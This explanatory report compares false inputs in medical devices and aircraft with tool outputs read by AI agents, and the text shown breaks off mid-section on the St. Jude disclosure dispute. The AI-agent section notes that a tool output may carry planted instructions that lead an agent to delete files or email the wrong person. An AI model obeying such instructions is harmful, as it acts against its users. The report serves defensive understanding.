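# Securing the Inputs of Autonomous Systems: Lessons from Medical Devices for AI Agents

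## How can one false input steer an autonomous system?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts without waiting for a person to approve each step. Examples include a simple thermostat, an insulin pump that sets its own dose, an airliner's flight control software and, more recently, an AI agent that reads a company's email and places its orders. An input is anything the system takes in and acts on, such as a sensor reading, a message, a command or a database search result. Inputs are the system's only contact with the world, so if one is wrong, the resulting action is usually wrong too, even when every other part works as intended.

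Medical devices are useful for studying this problem because they act directly on the body, regulators publish their failures, and security researchers have disclosed weaknesses that could let an outsider send false messages to pumps and implants. The makers of AI agents face a similar problem with much less experience.

### The closed loop

A closed loop is a system that measures, decides, acts and measures again without waiting for a person. Åström and Murray (2006), in a textbook on feedback, divide this work into sensing, computation and actuation. The actuator is the part that acts on the world, such as a pump, a pacing lead or a motor. One of their examples is how a healthy body regulates blood glucose. When glucose rises after a meal, the pancreas releases the hormone insulin and the body stores the excess. When glucose falls, the pancreas releases glucagon, a hormone with the opposite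 effect.

The bodies of many people with diabetes can no longer do this, but a machine can take over part of the job. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, describes one such machine in *Tandem Diabetes Care Issues Voluntary Medical Device Correction*. Tandem's dosing software, Control-IQ+, reads a glucose sensor on the user's body, predicts future glucose levels, and raises, lowers or suspends the pump's background flow of insulin accordingly.

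Engineers like feedback because it compensates for bad parts. *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2020) lists the ability to "make good systems from bad components" among feedback's benefits. But feedback can't compensate for every bad part, and a small example with invented numbers shows where it fails.

Suppose a controller gives 1.0 unit of insulin an hour, plus 0.01 unit for each mg/dL (milligram of glucose per decilitre of blood) the reading is above a target of 110, or minus 0.01 unit for each mg/dL below it. If the patient's true glucose is 180, the controller should give 1.0 + 0.01 × 70 = 1.7 units an hour. If the sensor wrongly reads 80, the controller gives 1.0 − 0.01 × 30 = 0.7 units. The controller calculates this dose correctly from the false reading, and the pump delivers it.

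We assume, for simplicity, that this person needs 1.2 units an hour to hold glucose steady at any level. When the loop runs with every part working, glucose settles at 130, because the rule yields 1.2 units an hour at that reading.

If the pump instead delivers only 90% of what the controller orders, glucose rises, the sensor registers the rise, and the controller increases its order until it reaches 1.33 units, of which the pump delivers 1.2. Glucose settles at about 143, 13 higher than before. Without feedback, a fixed order of 1.2 units would deliver only 1.08, and glucose would keep rising.

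In the final case, the pump works again, but the sensor reads 100 too low. Glucose rises here too, and it stops rising when the reading reaches 130, at which point true glucose is 230. The pump is then delivering 1.2 units an hour and the screen shows 130, both the same as on a normal day, so nothing in the loop reveals the error.

Better controllers keep a running total of past errors and go on adjusting until the error disappears. Engineers call this integral action, and Åström gives a one-line proof that in a stable loop it drives the error to zero. But the error in question is the gap between the target and the reading. Integral action therefore cures the weak pump completely and does nothing for the bad sensor:

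| Invented case | Simple rule: reading / true glucose | With integral action: reading / true glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Every part works | 130 / 130 | 110 / 110 |
| Pump delivers 10% too little | 143 / 143 | 110 / 110 |
| Sensor reads 100 too low | 130 / 230 | 110 / 210 |

The general result takes only a few lines. Let P stand for how strongly the process responds to the actuator (here, how far glucose moves for a given change in insulin) and C for how strongly the controller responds to an error. Their product, L = PC, is the strength of the loop. Two quantities follow from it:

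S = 1 / (1 + L) and T = L / (1 + L), so that S + T = 1.

S is the fraction of an outside disturbance, such as a meal or a weak pump, that remains after feedback. T is the fraction of a sensor error that feedback passes on to the controlled value, with its sign reversed, so a reading that is too low produces a true value that is too high. If the loop gain L is 99, the loop removes 99% of a disturbance and passes on 99% of a sensor error. Strengthening the loop to shrink S pushes T towards 1.

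MIT's *Lecture 9* (2012), a set of course notes, presents good tracking of a target and low sensitivity to sensor error as mutually exclusive goals. In most systems the target changes slowly and sensor noise changes quickly, so designers usually make the control loop respond strongly to slow changes and weakly to fast ones. This suppresses the noise, but the loop still closely follows a sensor error that is constant or grows over days.

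Offsets of that kind are common. *Sensor Performance Specifications* (Bernstein, 2001) describes how a sensor's response drifts with temperature, humidity, ageing and wear, most commonly as a uniform shift in the output. *Setpoint tracking with actuator offset and sensor bias* (Chandrasekar and Bernstein, 2007) proves that, for systems with one input and one output, a standard feedback arrangement cannot bring the process to its target when the actuator has an offset and the sensor has a bias. The correction has to come from outside the loop, from a second measurement or a person who notices the error.

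### Failures without an attacker

Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 is a wearable glucose sensor that shows its readings on a phone app or a small reader. On 24 November 2025, Abbott told customers to stop using certain Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors because they read lower than true glucose, the same direction of error as in the invented example. By 7 January 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths*, published earlier in the recall, reported that about 3 million sensors were affected. About 60 of the injuries known at that point had happened in the United States, and none of the US cases was fatal.

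In this case, people acted on the sensor's readings. The FDA describes users who, trusting a low number, might eat too much carbohydrate or skip or delay their insulin. It attributes none of the harm to pumps that dose automatically. It advises anyone whose readings do not match their symptoms to test with a blood glucose meter, which provides a second, independent measurement. That advice works only for someone who has symptoms and connects them with the sensor.

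A little over a year earlier, Abbott had recalled three lots of Libre 3 sensors for the opposite error. Those sensors could read too high, which can lead to too much insulin and dangerously low blood sugar. The FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM) Sensor Recall* lists two injuries and no deaths. A system therefore can't ensure safety just by giving less insulin whenever it is in doubt. That rule would have protected people from the 2024 sensors but made matters worse with the 2025 ones.

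Some false inputs to automatic insulin dosing have not come from the glucose sensor. In February 2025 Tandem began correcting a version of its pump software that mishandled gaps in the sensor's signal. When the connection lapsed and glucose was above 255 mg/dL at the start or end of the gap, the software filled in the missing trend incorrectly. The pump could then give too much or too little insulin, according to the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025). The software introduced this error, so every reading the sensor sent may have been accurate.

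A second Tandem recall, in November 2026, involved the alarm for a blocked insulin line, which is meant to protect people from losing insulin without knowing it. In certain Mobi pumps, a false input set off the alarm when the line was clear, and the pump then suspended insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), which relays the regulator's announcement, reports 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths as of 28 October.

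The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-documented case outside medicine. Its engines are larger and sit further forward than those of the previous 737, and in a few unusual manoeuvres they made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. Boeing's remedy was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, a movable surface at the tail. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side, but MCAS acted on only one of them.

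Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed shortly after take-off within five months. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. FAA (2020), the US Federal Aviation Administration's review clearing the aircraft to return to service, found that in both crashes false data from a single angle-of-attack sensor triggered MCAS, an automated flight control function, which pushed the nose down.

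The sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was a replacement that a repair shop had miscalibrated. It was off by 21 degrees, according to HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*, and nobody caught the error at installation. The aircraft checked its sensors only for electrical failure. A miscalibrated sensor, or one with a bent vane, still has a working circuit, so its reading went to the flight computer marked as valid. The FAA calls this "valid erroneous" data.

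Two design choices then caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly in response to a bad reading. Pilots could stop MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but releasing them reset the software, and it pushed again five seconds later. Each push also moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, regardless of its position. The pushes added up until the crew could no longer hold the nose up with the control column alone.

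The crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight had faced the same fault, switched off the stabiliser motor and landed safely. After the first crash, the FAA took that flight as a sign that an average crew could handle the problem with existing procedures, and it ordered a revised procedure as an interim measure. The second crash came four months later. For the redesign, the FAA required that safe flight not depend on how quickly a crew carries out an emergency procedure.

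Investigators still disagree about why the Ethiopian sensor failed. Ethiopia's accident bureau blamed electrical faults that disabled the sensor's heater. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2023) concluded that a foreign object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane. Both agree on the part MCAS played, and the dispute hardly matters for the software's design, since a bad repair, a bird or a failed heater would each have given it the same kind of false reading. According to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), Indonesian investigators listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor as one of nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash.

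Boeing's redesign attacks the problem at several points:

- The software now compares the two sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, MCAS shuts off for the rest of the flight and a warning light comes on.
- MCAS can push only once for each episode of high angle. Using the trim switch no longer resets it.
- A limit on total stabiliser movement leaves the pilots enough control to fly level with the column alone.

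Boeing set the disagreement threshold at 5.5 degrees to allow for normal differences between sensors on opposite sides of the fuselage. When two sensors disagree by more than that, the software cannot tell which is wrong, so it disables MCAS. With three or more sensors, a system can use the majority reading. If the aircraft detects an electrical failure in one sensor, MCAS still runs on the other. The FAA accepted this because a bad reading from the remaining sensor could cause at most one limited nose-down push.

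### Faults, attacks and three security terms

These failures were all faults, or unintended errors. A fault can occur when a part breaks or drifts, a technician miscalibrates it, or a programmer overlooks a case. In an attack, someone deliberately alters an input, blocks it, or sends a spoofed input, which is a fake made to look like a true one. The controller responds to a false reading the same way in either case. The invented controller gives 0.7 units for a reading of 80 whether a defective sensor or an attacker produced it.

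Outside the control loop, it matters whether a false input is accidental or deliberate, because that changes the odds. The FAA treats a second, independent sensor failure on the same flight as extremely improbable. That is sound for bird strikes and bad repairs, but not for a person who sets out to falsify both sensors. An attacker can also pick the worst moment, keep the false value within the range that a check tolerates, and repeat the attack on many devices. A safety case that relies on such coincidences being rare needs to be rebuilt once someone might cause them deliberately.

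Security engineers use three terms for what an input needs before a system can rely on it. Authentication means checking that an input comes from the source it names, so that a pump accepts readings only from its own user's sensor. Integrity means that nobody has altered the input on its way. Availability means that the input arrives when the system needs it. The gap in the signal to Tandem's pumps was a loss of availability, and it became dangerous when the software replaced the missing readings with bad estimates.

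An input can satisfy all three terms and still be false. A recalled Libre 3 sensor was the user's own, and its reading could reach the phone promptly and unaltered but still be wrong. Readings from Lion Air's miscalibrated sensor would have passed the same tests. Cryptography, the usual means of securing messages, can establish who sent a number and that it arrived intact, but not that the sender measured correctly. An input that gives no command but misstates the facts on which the system acts is called false data.

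### AI agents and their tool outputs

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text. An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools or machines, for example by searching the web, querying a database, sending a message or running code. The agent reads what the tool or machine returns, called the tool output, and uses it to decide its next step. This is a closed loop in which the tool output takes the place of the sensor reading.

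In another invented case, a hospital tells an agent to keep a ward's stock of insulin above 50 vials. The shelf holds 20, but someone has typed an extra zero, so the stock database returns 200 and the agent orders nothing. The ward uses five vials a day and the database subtracts five a day, so the figure falls just as a true one would. After four days the shelf is empty but the database shows 180, so the agent has still ordered nothing, and a nurse will discover the shortage before it does.

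Tool outputs also tell an agent whether its own actions worked, so it can correct a failure only if those outputs report the failure accurately. If an order fails and the supplier's website returns an error, the agent can try again, much as the invented controller made up for its weak pump. If the website instead returns a confirmation for the failed order, the agent has no reason to retry.

The comparison has limits. An insulin controller cannot check a reading against another source, whereas an agent with several tools could check the delivery records or message the ward. Whether it does depends on the model, its instructions and the access its owner allows. However, a glucose reading is only a number, while a tool output may be a page of text from a stranger, which may include instructions that the agent wrongly follows.

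The size of a mistake is also harder to bound for an agent. Under the invented insulin rule, a designer can calculate before anyone wears the pump that a reading off by 100 mg/dL shifts the dose by exactly 1.0 unit an hour. An agent has no such fixed figure, because the effect of one false line in a tool output depends on what else the agent has read and which tools it can use. The line may change nothing, or it may lead the agent to cancel an order, delete a file or email the wrong person.

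## What weaknesses have been disclosed in implanted and connected medical devices?

The false inputs behind the Libre 3 injuries and the 737 MAX crashes were accidental. Since 2008, security researchers and a few device makers have shown that a person could deliberately feed false inputs to medical devices. The public cases differ mainly in where a check was missing. Some devices accepted wireless commands without verifying who had sent them. In others, a fake physical signal could reach the sensor. In still other cases, the weakness was in supporting equipment, such as the machine a clinic uses to adjust an implant.

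Researchers tested these weaknesses in laboratories or on their own equipment, not on patients. No maker, regulator or researcher in these cases knew of an attack that had harmed a patient, though they would have had trouble noticing such an attack.

### Commands accepted without proof of the sender

An implantable defibrillator monitors the heart and delivers an electric shock when the rhythm becomes dangerously fast. After surgery, doctors adjust it by radio with a machine called a programmer. Humayed, Lin and colleagues point out in *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2017) that without a wireless link, a surgeon would have to remove the implant to adjust it. The implant must therefore accept commands from outside the body, and the patient's safety depends on which commands it accepts.

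Halperin and colleagues (2008), in *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators*, tested an implant model that had been on the US market since 2003. They worked out part of its protocol, the rules by which the implant and its external programmer exchange messages, and sent their own messages. Two months later, Denning, Kohno and Fu (2008) summarized the possible attacks on that model in *Absence Makes the Heart Grow Fonder*. An outsider could read the patient's name and diagnosis, turn off the implant's therapies, and induce fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping blood. Doctors sometimes induce fibrillation briefly to test whether the implant ends it, so an attacker could use the same function by sending a valid command, without making the implant malfunction.

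Similar findings about insulin pumps followed in 2011. Jay Radcliffe, a security researcher with diabetes, tested his own equipment and found flaws that could let an attacker control a pump remotely and alter the readout of a blood-sugar monitor (Robertson, *Insulin pumps, monitors vulnerable to hacking*, 2011). Li, Raghunathan and Jha demonstrated laboratory attacks on a popular diabetes system in *Hijacking an insulin pump* (2011). In October, Barnaby Jack of the security company McAfee told The Washington Times (2011) that he could keep a pump dispensing until it was empty. A typical pump holds about 300 units, more than ten days' supply for the person in the invented example, who needs 1.2 units an hour.

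The false command in Radcliffe's finding would dose the patient directly, while the false reading would lead the patient or the controller to choose the wrong dose.

Medtronic, which made the pump, disputed the flaw's severity, calling the risk of deliberate tampering "extremely low" in MITRE's *CVE-2011-3386* (2011), the flaw's entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses. Eight years later, Medtronic reported a weakness of the same class to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It affected older Medtronic pumps, including all four models in the 2011 entry, according to CISA's *Medtronic MiniMed 508 and Paradigm Series Insulin Pumps*.

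By then CISA had also published a warning about Medtronic's heart implants. Many of the company's defibrillators use a radio protocol called Conexus to communicate with clinic programmers and with monitors in patients' homes. In March 2019, researchers from Clever Security, KU Leuven, the University of Birmingham and a Leuven hospital disclosed that Conexus had no authentication or encryption. The weakness affected hundreds of thousands of implants, programmers and monitors, according to Mulero (2019), in *FDA, DHS Alert to Cybersecurity Flaws Affecting Medtronic Cardiac Devices, Programmers, Monitors*.

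According to CISA's *Medtronic Conexus Radio Frequency Telemetry Protocol (Update C)*, an attacker within short range of an implant could, while its radio was active, intercept, alter or forge messages and change the contents of the implant's memory. CISA scored the weakness 9.3 out of 10 for severity and rated the attack's complexity as low.

Medtronic (2019) gave a much calmer account, arguing that harming a patient would take detailed knowledge of medical devices, wireless telemetry and electrophysiology (the study of the heart's electrical activity). It said that in a clinic, a health professional in the same room has to switch on the wireless link. Elsewhere, the link is active only for limited periods that an outsider could not easily predict, and its range is typically no more than 6 metres.

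Both accounts can be right. CISA's score reflects how easily an attacker can send a false message once they are close enough and the radio is on. Medtronic was estimating how likely it is that an attacker will be there at that moment and know what to send. Patients care more about that likelihood, but Medtronic's estimate depends on skill and opportunity being scarce, and neither is guaranteed to stay scarce over the years an implant remains in the chest.

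In *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Affecting Medtronic Implantable Cardiac Devices, Programmers, and Home Monitors* (2019), the FDA confirmed that an outsider could exploit the weaknesses to manipulate a device. It still advised doctors not to replace an implant for this reason alone, and told patients to keep their home monitors plugged in because the benefits of monitoring outweighed the practical risk. Doctors could not switch off the wireless link instead, because the affected implants have no setting for that.

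Medtronic released updates for some of the affected models between January 2020 and June 2021. The company says they reduce the part of the implant open to attack and shorten the time the link is active. It mentions no new check on who is sending, so the updates seem to give an impostor less opportunity without enabling the implant to recognise one. Other makers have had similar problems. St. Jude Medical's heart implants were the subject of a public dispute in 2016, and Abbott, which bought the company, issued a firmware update for its pacemakers the next year.

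The 2022 case involved a more limited weakness, which the maker found through its own testing. MiniMed (2022), Medtronic's diabetes business, told users of its 600 series insulin pumps that someone nearby could gain access to the pump while it was pairing with its glucose transmitter, blood glucose meter or other components. That person could cause an unwanted dose, or slow or stop the insulin. Nobody could do this over the internet. The FDA issued its own alert on 20 September, according to ACP's *Alert warns about cybersecurity risk with insulin pump system* (2022).

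Pairing lets a device distinguish its own components from others, but the distinction is only as reliable as the pairing process. MiniMed did not need to replace any pumps. It told users to pair their devices in private and to turn off Remote Bolus, a remote dosing feature that was on by default. It also told them not to accept a blood glucose reading they had not initiated, calibrate with it, or take insulin based on it. This last instruction concerns false data rather than false commands, and it relies on the patient to do the checking.

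### A fake signal at the sensor

Authentication would not have prevented the next two attacks, because the wire from an implant into the heart carries a small voltage, not a message, so there is no sender to check.

In 2013 Denis Foo Kune and colleagues used radio interference to fake an erratic heartbeat in the sensing circuits of pacemakers and defibrillators. A pacemaker withholds its pulse when it senses a natural beat, so a fake beat can stop it from pacing. A defibrillator may treat a fake racing rhythm as a real one. Medical Xpress' *Security risks found in sensors for heart devices, consumer electronics* (2013), which reproduces the University of Michigan's announcement, describes both outcomes as theoretical for patients. The researchers worked with a patient simulator and a bath of salt water, which imitates the body's electrical properties.

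The attack worked at up to 1 to 2 metres with the device in open air, but only at about 5 centimetres with the device and its leads in the salt water, according to USSLab's *Ghost Talk*, a summary from a co-author's laboratory. Patients are already advised to keep sources of interference at least 27 centimetres from the chest, so an attacker would have to get well inside that distance. Kevin Fu, one of the researchers, said people with implants could remain confident in them. He was more worried about newer sensors worn on the body, which lack that shielding.

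The same team found consumer microphones easier to fool. In one test, the researchers replaced the speech on one side of a web call with a song while the room was silent. In another, they forged a caller's keypad choices on an automated banking line and switched its language from English to Spanish. An attacker could forge spoken instructions to an AI agent in the same way.

Infusion pumps deliver fluids and medicines into a patient's vein, and some models control the flow by counting the falling drops with a sensor. In *This Ain't Your Dose*, Park, Son and colleagues (2016) falsified the physical signal at the drip sensors of two pumps. Over ten minutes, they could make a pump deliver as much as 3.33 times or as little as 0.65 times the intended amount. At an ordered rate of 120 millilitres an hour, the patient would receive about 67 or 13 millilitres in that time instead of 20.

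As in the invented insulin loop, the sensor is biased, but here someone chose the bias. The researchers also bypassed the pumps' alarms through a flaw in how the firmware handled the sensor's output. Hospitals rely on an alarm to catch a controller's mistakes, but it can't do that if it uses the same false signal as the controller.

Sensors draw this kind of attack because they sit on the border between a system and its surroundings and are exposed to both, as Yu, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) explain in *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World*. Actuators take no input directly from the physical world, so an attacker usually has to send one a false command to misuse it.

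### The equipment around the device

An implant that accepts only its programmer's commands is still at risk if someone tampers with the programmer. In October 2018 the FDA warned about the internet connection that two models of Medtronic programmer used to download their software, as Brennan reported in *FDA Warns of Cyber Vulnerability in Medtronic Implantable Cardiac Devices* (2018). Medtronic responded by disabling internet updates for some 34,000 programmers worldwide, according to Medical Brief's *FDA warns on cybersecurity vulnerabilities in Medtronic devices*.

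Home monitors pass data from the implant to the clinic, so a tampered monitor could mislead the doctor. The Conexus weakness affected these monitors as well as the implants. Medtronic and the FDA told patients to use only monitors directly from their healthcare provider or the manufacturer. According to CISA, Medtronic also advised users not to connect unapproved devices to the monitors.

The Contec CMS8000 is a patient monitor that displays vital signs such as heartbeat, temperature and blood pressure. It gives no treatment, but nurses act on what it shows, so a false number on the screen can do the same harm as a false reading in a pump. CISA analysed three versions of the monitor's firmware and found a hidden function tied to a fixed internet address, along with a leak of patient data (*Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor*, 2025). An anonymous researcher had reported the weaknesses. According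 to CISA's *Contec Health CMS8000 Patient Monitor (Update A)*, the function bypasses the monitor's network settings and could let an outsider overwrite files on the device.

The FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025) adds that an attacker could exploit every vulnerable monitor on a network at the same time. A second CMS8000 at the bedside would therefore be a poor check on the first. The FDA told hospitals to take the monitors off their networks, stop using any that depended on remote monitoring, and look for mismatches between the displayed vital signs and the patient's actual condition. In July 2025 Contec released a patch that removed all networking, so a patched monitor shows its readings only to people in the room.

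Claroty, a security company, examined the firmware and disagreed, concluding in *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?* that the function was most likely an insecure design and not a hidden backdoor. According to SecurityWeek's *Contec Patient Monitors Not Malicious, but Still Pose Big Risk to Healthcare*, Claroty's main evidence is that the operator's manual includes the address, with instructions for hospitals to assign it to their own central monitoring server. Companies that resell the monitor under other names give the same instructions.

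The FDA defines a backdoor as hidden functionality that users are not told about, so it is reasonable to ask whether the manual disclosed the function. Claroty has the stronger argument on intent, because a maker that meant to spy through an address would be unlikely to print it in the manual. But a hospital that read the manual would have learned of an address for its own server, and might not have learned that the monitor would look for new software at an address on the public internet.

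Claroty said the distinction should change how urgently hospitals respond. It still built a working attack that took control of a monitor, and it recommended replacing the monitors unless the maker changed the firmware. Whoever controls the address could exploit the weakness, whatever the designers intended.

Some medical software takes its inputs from devices that its maker neither built nor chose. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024) examines products that use machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules. One example is an FDA-authorised app that recommends insulin doses. It works with any approved blood glucose meter and with nine models of continuous glucose monitor from several companies. Its developer cannot know which device a given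 patient will connect, or what weaknesses that device has.

In a demonstration, researchers exploited a known weakness in the wireless link between a glucose meter and an app to feed false readings to software that predicts glucose. The app's maker does not disclose its prediction method, so the researchers used a published one. The experiment therefore shows that this type of system is open to attack, but not that the commercial app would have given a dangerous dose.

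They also reviewed 20 of the 521 machine-learning devices the FDA had authorised by late 2022, covering 13 medical specialties, and found published attacks against most of the types of algorithm those devices use. They caution that this identifies possible risks but does not prove that any particular product is vulnerable.

Their strongest argument is that makers who assess one device at a time will miss risks that arise when devices are used together. A phone that leaks a patient's meal times and recent insulin doses looks like a minor privacy problem, and a meter that lets someone change its readings looks like a separate, more serious one. Together they are worse than either alone, because the leaked history helps an attacker choose false readings that fit what the software expects.

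Hospitals also depend on software that carries or reads other machines' data. *CISA ICS Advisory / ICS Medical Advisory（2026年12月01日）* (2026), from JVN, a Japanese catalogue of software weaknesses, lists two CISA medical advisories. One covers Mirth Connect, which passes records between hospital systems, and the other covers DCMTK, a toolkit for handling medical images. JVN's *CISA ICS Advisory / ICS Medical Advisory（2026年10月15日）* (2026) lists advisories CISA published in October on dcm4che, another imaging toolkit, and Torrent Suite, which processes genetic sequencing data. A weakness that let someone alter data in such software would affect every person and program that relied on the result, even if the original instrument had measured correctly.

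### Why designers trusted the inputs

An implanted defibrillator runs on a small battery that a surgeon has to operate to replace, and every computation that checks a message uses some of its charge. Halperin and colleagues therefore proposed defences designed to draw no power from the battery.

Securing an implant can also interfere with emergency care. An unconscious patient may arrive at a hospital that has never treated them, and the staff may need to read the implant or change its settings within minutes. If the implant accepts connections only from the patient's own clinic, it blocks the emergency staff as well as attackers. For this reason, Denning and colleagues framed implant security as a balance between security and safety. An insecure implant exposes the patient to attack, but attackers are rare, and an inaccessible implant could endanger the patient in any emergency.

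Medical devices have long service lives, so old design decisions stay in effect for years. The defibrillator that Halperin and colleagues examined had come to market five years earlier, and the pumps in the 2011 entry were still on CISA's list in 2019. A designer may correctly judge that few people have the skill to forge a message, but that may change before the last device leaves service.

Klonoff, Paul and Kohno observe in *A Review of the Security of Insulin Pump Infusion Systems* that insulin pump systems became more complex as they gained useful features. A pump that a patient sets by hand has few inputs to protect, but one that also works with a glucose sensor, a meter and a computer accessory has several. These connections were added for convenience before anyone treated them as a risk.

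These reasons do not cover every case. Limited battery life doesn't explain weak security in an insulin pump, whose owner can change or recharge the battery without surgery, or in a bedside monitor that plugs into the wall. Emergency access doesn't explain why a monitor would accept new software from an address outside the hospital. In those cases the simplest explanation is that the designers did not expect an attack. Foo Kune said of the equipment his team tested that "these analog devices generally trust what they receive from their sensors". Elnawawy and colleagues found that makers usually concentrate on accuracy and on failures not caused by an attacker.

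Designers protected devices against accidents, and some of that protection, such as the body's shielding of heart implants, also works against attackers. Short radio range is a weaker protection. A designer who relies on it to identify users assumes that anyone close enough to communicate is a clinician or the patient, which is usually true in a consulting room but not on a train.

### Has anyone used these weaknesses against a patient?

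The available statements all point the same way:

| Weakness | What was known of attacks or harm | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with heart sensing | No case of a hacker corrupting an implanted heart device | The researchers, May 2013 |
| Software downloads to Medtronic programmers | No reports of patient harm | FDA, October 2018 |
| Conexus | No cyberattack, privacy breach or patient harm | Medtronic, June 2021 |
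| MiniMed 600 pairing | No evidence that unauthorised access had occurred | MiniMed, September 2022 |
| Contec CMS8000 | No cybersecurity incidents, injuries or deaths | FDA, January 2025 |

These statements are weaker evidence than they look, because someone has to suspect an attack before reporting it. Barth's *Doctors at RSA simulate emergency overdose caused by hacked medical pump* describes a staged emergency at a security conference, based on weaknesses that the researcher Billy Rios found in a Hospira drug pump in 2014. When the doctor in the exercise learned that the pump's whole bag was empty, she suspected a malfunction. She said afterwards that she had never really thought to look at the bag. Doctors outside a hacking conference would have even less reason to suspect tampering.

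The false inputs behind the recalls of Abbott's sensors and Tandem's pumps became visible because, in each case, one defect affected many people in the same way, which gave the maker a pattern to find. An attack on a single patient would leave only one unexplained overdose. Elnawawy and colleagues expect even trained staff to struggle to recognise a bad output because patients' responses vary so much.

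Still, such attacks are probably rare. Many of the demonstrated attacks require someone with unusual knowledge to be near the victim at the right moment, and they offer no obvious way to make money. Someone who wants to hurt a person a few metres away has easier ways to do it. This reasoning applies better to implants and pumps than to the Contec monitor, because an attacker could reach many of those monitors at once over a network.

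Criminals do attack medical devices for other purposes. When the FDA published the MiniMed alert, John Riggi, the American Hospital Association's cybersecurity adviser, said the FBI had warned a week earlier of attackers exploiting weaknesses in medical devices. He said attackers could use the devices to enter hospital networks, which could disrupt operations, threaten patient safety and compromise data. The warning included no case in which an attacker changed a patient's dose or heart rhythm.

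## How are such weaknesses reported, and who decides what the public is told?

Many of these weaknesses became public through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the weakness privately to the maker, the maker prepares a repair, and the two agree on a publication date. Nobody has sole control over what the public learns. The maker decides what to repair, a government agency can issue its own warning, and the finder can publish at any time without the maker's consent. The finder's ability to publish usually determines the timing, because a maker can delay a repair for years but cannot easily stop an outsider from describing the flaw.

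### From a private report to a public advisory

The finder may be a university group, a security company, a hospital or the maker's own test team. The maker acknowledges the report, tries to reproduce the problem and works out which products have it. If the maker does not reply, or several companies' products share the flaw, the finder can turn to a coordinator, an organisation that passes information between the parties and helps them agree on a publication date. One coordinator, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, publishes after 45 days by default, whether or not a fix exists. CISA does similar work for the US government and issued several of the advisories in the previous section.

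The flaw is then rated for severity, usually with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which takes into account how close an attacker must be, how difficult the attack is, and whether it exposes, alters or blocks data. FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) recommends a score of this kind but asks makers to weigh it against the possible harm to a patient, on a scale from negligible (temporary discomfort) to catastrophic (death). A flaw in an insulin pump may matter far more than an equally exploitable one in a thermometer. The maker must then decide whether or not the risk to patients is controlled.

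If it is not, the maker repairs the device or offers a compensating control, a measure that lowers the risk from an unrepaired weakness. Medtronic used one in 2018 when it disabled internet updates for its programmers. The FDA warns that a control should not create more risk than the weakness did.

On the agreed date, the parties publish an advisory. It typically lists the affected models, the kind of weakness, what an attacker could do and what users should do, but leaves out the steps of the attack.

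Two international standards describe how a maker should handle reported weaknesses. ISO/IEC 29147 covers dealings with outsiders, from receiving a report to publishing an advisory, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers investigation and repair inside the company. The FDA recognises both. Neither sets deadlines, so these come from regulators, coordinators and the people who find the weaknesses, and they vary widely.

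### What the FDA expects of makers

US rules require device makers to tell the FDA promptly about certain corrections and removals. In its 2016 guidance the FDA offers not to enforce that duty for an uncontrolled security risk if the maker meets four conditions:

- The maker knows of no deaths or serious injuries linked to the weakness.
- Within 30 days of learning of it, the maker tells customers, identifies interim controls and draws up a repair plan.
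- Within 60 days, the maker distributes a tested repair that brings the risk down to an acceptable level.
- The maker belongs to a group through which companies share information about threats to medical devices.

A maker therefore has to meet the 30- and 60-day deadlines to be excused from filing a report. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, an outsider could reprogram a defibrillator. Its maker sends out a patch within 60 days but must still report because it does not belong to an information-sharing group. Doing nothing has more serious consequences, since the FDA may treat a device with an unrepaired, uncontrolled risk as violating the law.

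FDA's *Cybersecurity*, the agency's index of its work on the subject, still lists the 2016 guidance as final. The guidance's current copy opens with a note that makers should check it against quality rules that took effect in February 2026, but the 30- and 60-day timelines have not changed and remain recommendations.

Congress has since made part of the process compulsory. Under a law that took effect on 29 March 2023, a maker seeking authorisation for a connected device must submit a plan for handling weaknesses found after sale. The plan must include coordinated disclosure procedures, according to the trade magazine 24x7. The law sets no deadline in days, and it applies to devices already on the market only if the maker seeks a new authorisation from the FDA. The FDA revised its guidance on these submissions again in February 2026, according to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

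### St. Jude Medical and the short seller

In August 2016 the investment firm Muddy Waters published a report alleging dangerous security flaws in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical. As a short seller, Muddy Waters borrows shares, sells them, and profits if it can buy them back at a lower price. The findings came from MedSec, a small security company that had taken them to Muddy Waters before telling St. Jude. MedSec's payment depended partly on how the bet against St. Jude's shares turned out.

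MedSec's chief executive, Justine Bone, expected criticism for this. She argued that St. Jude had a record of neglecting security and would probably have ignored a private report or tied MedSec up in litigation. She also said that patients deserved to know and that MedSec needed to recover the cost of its research.

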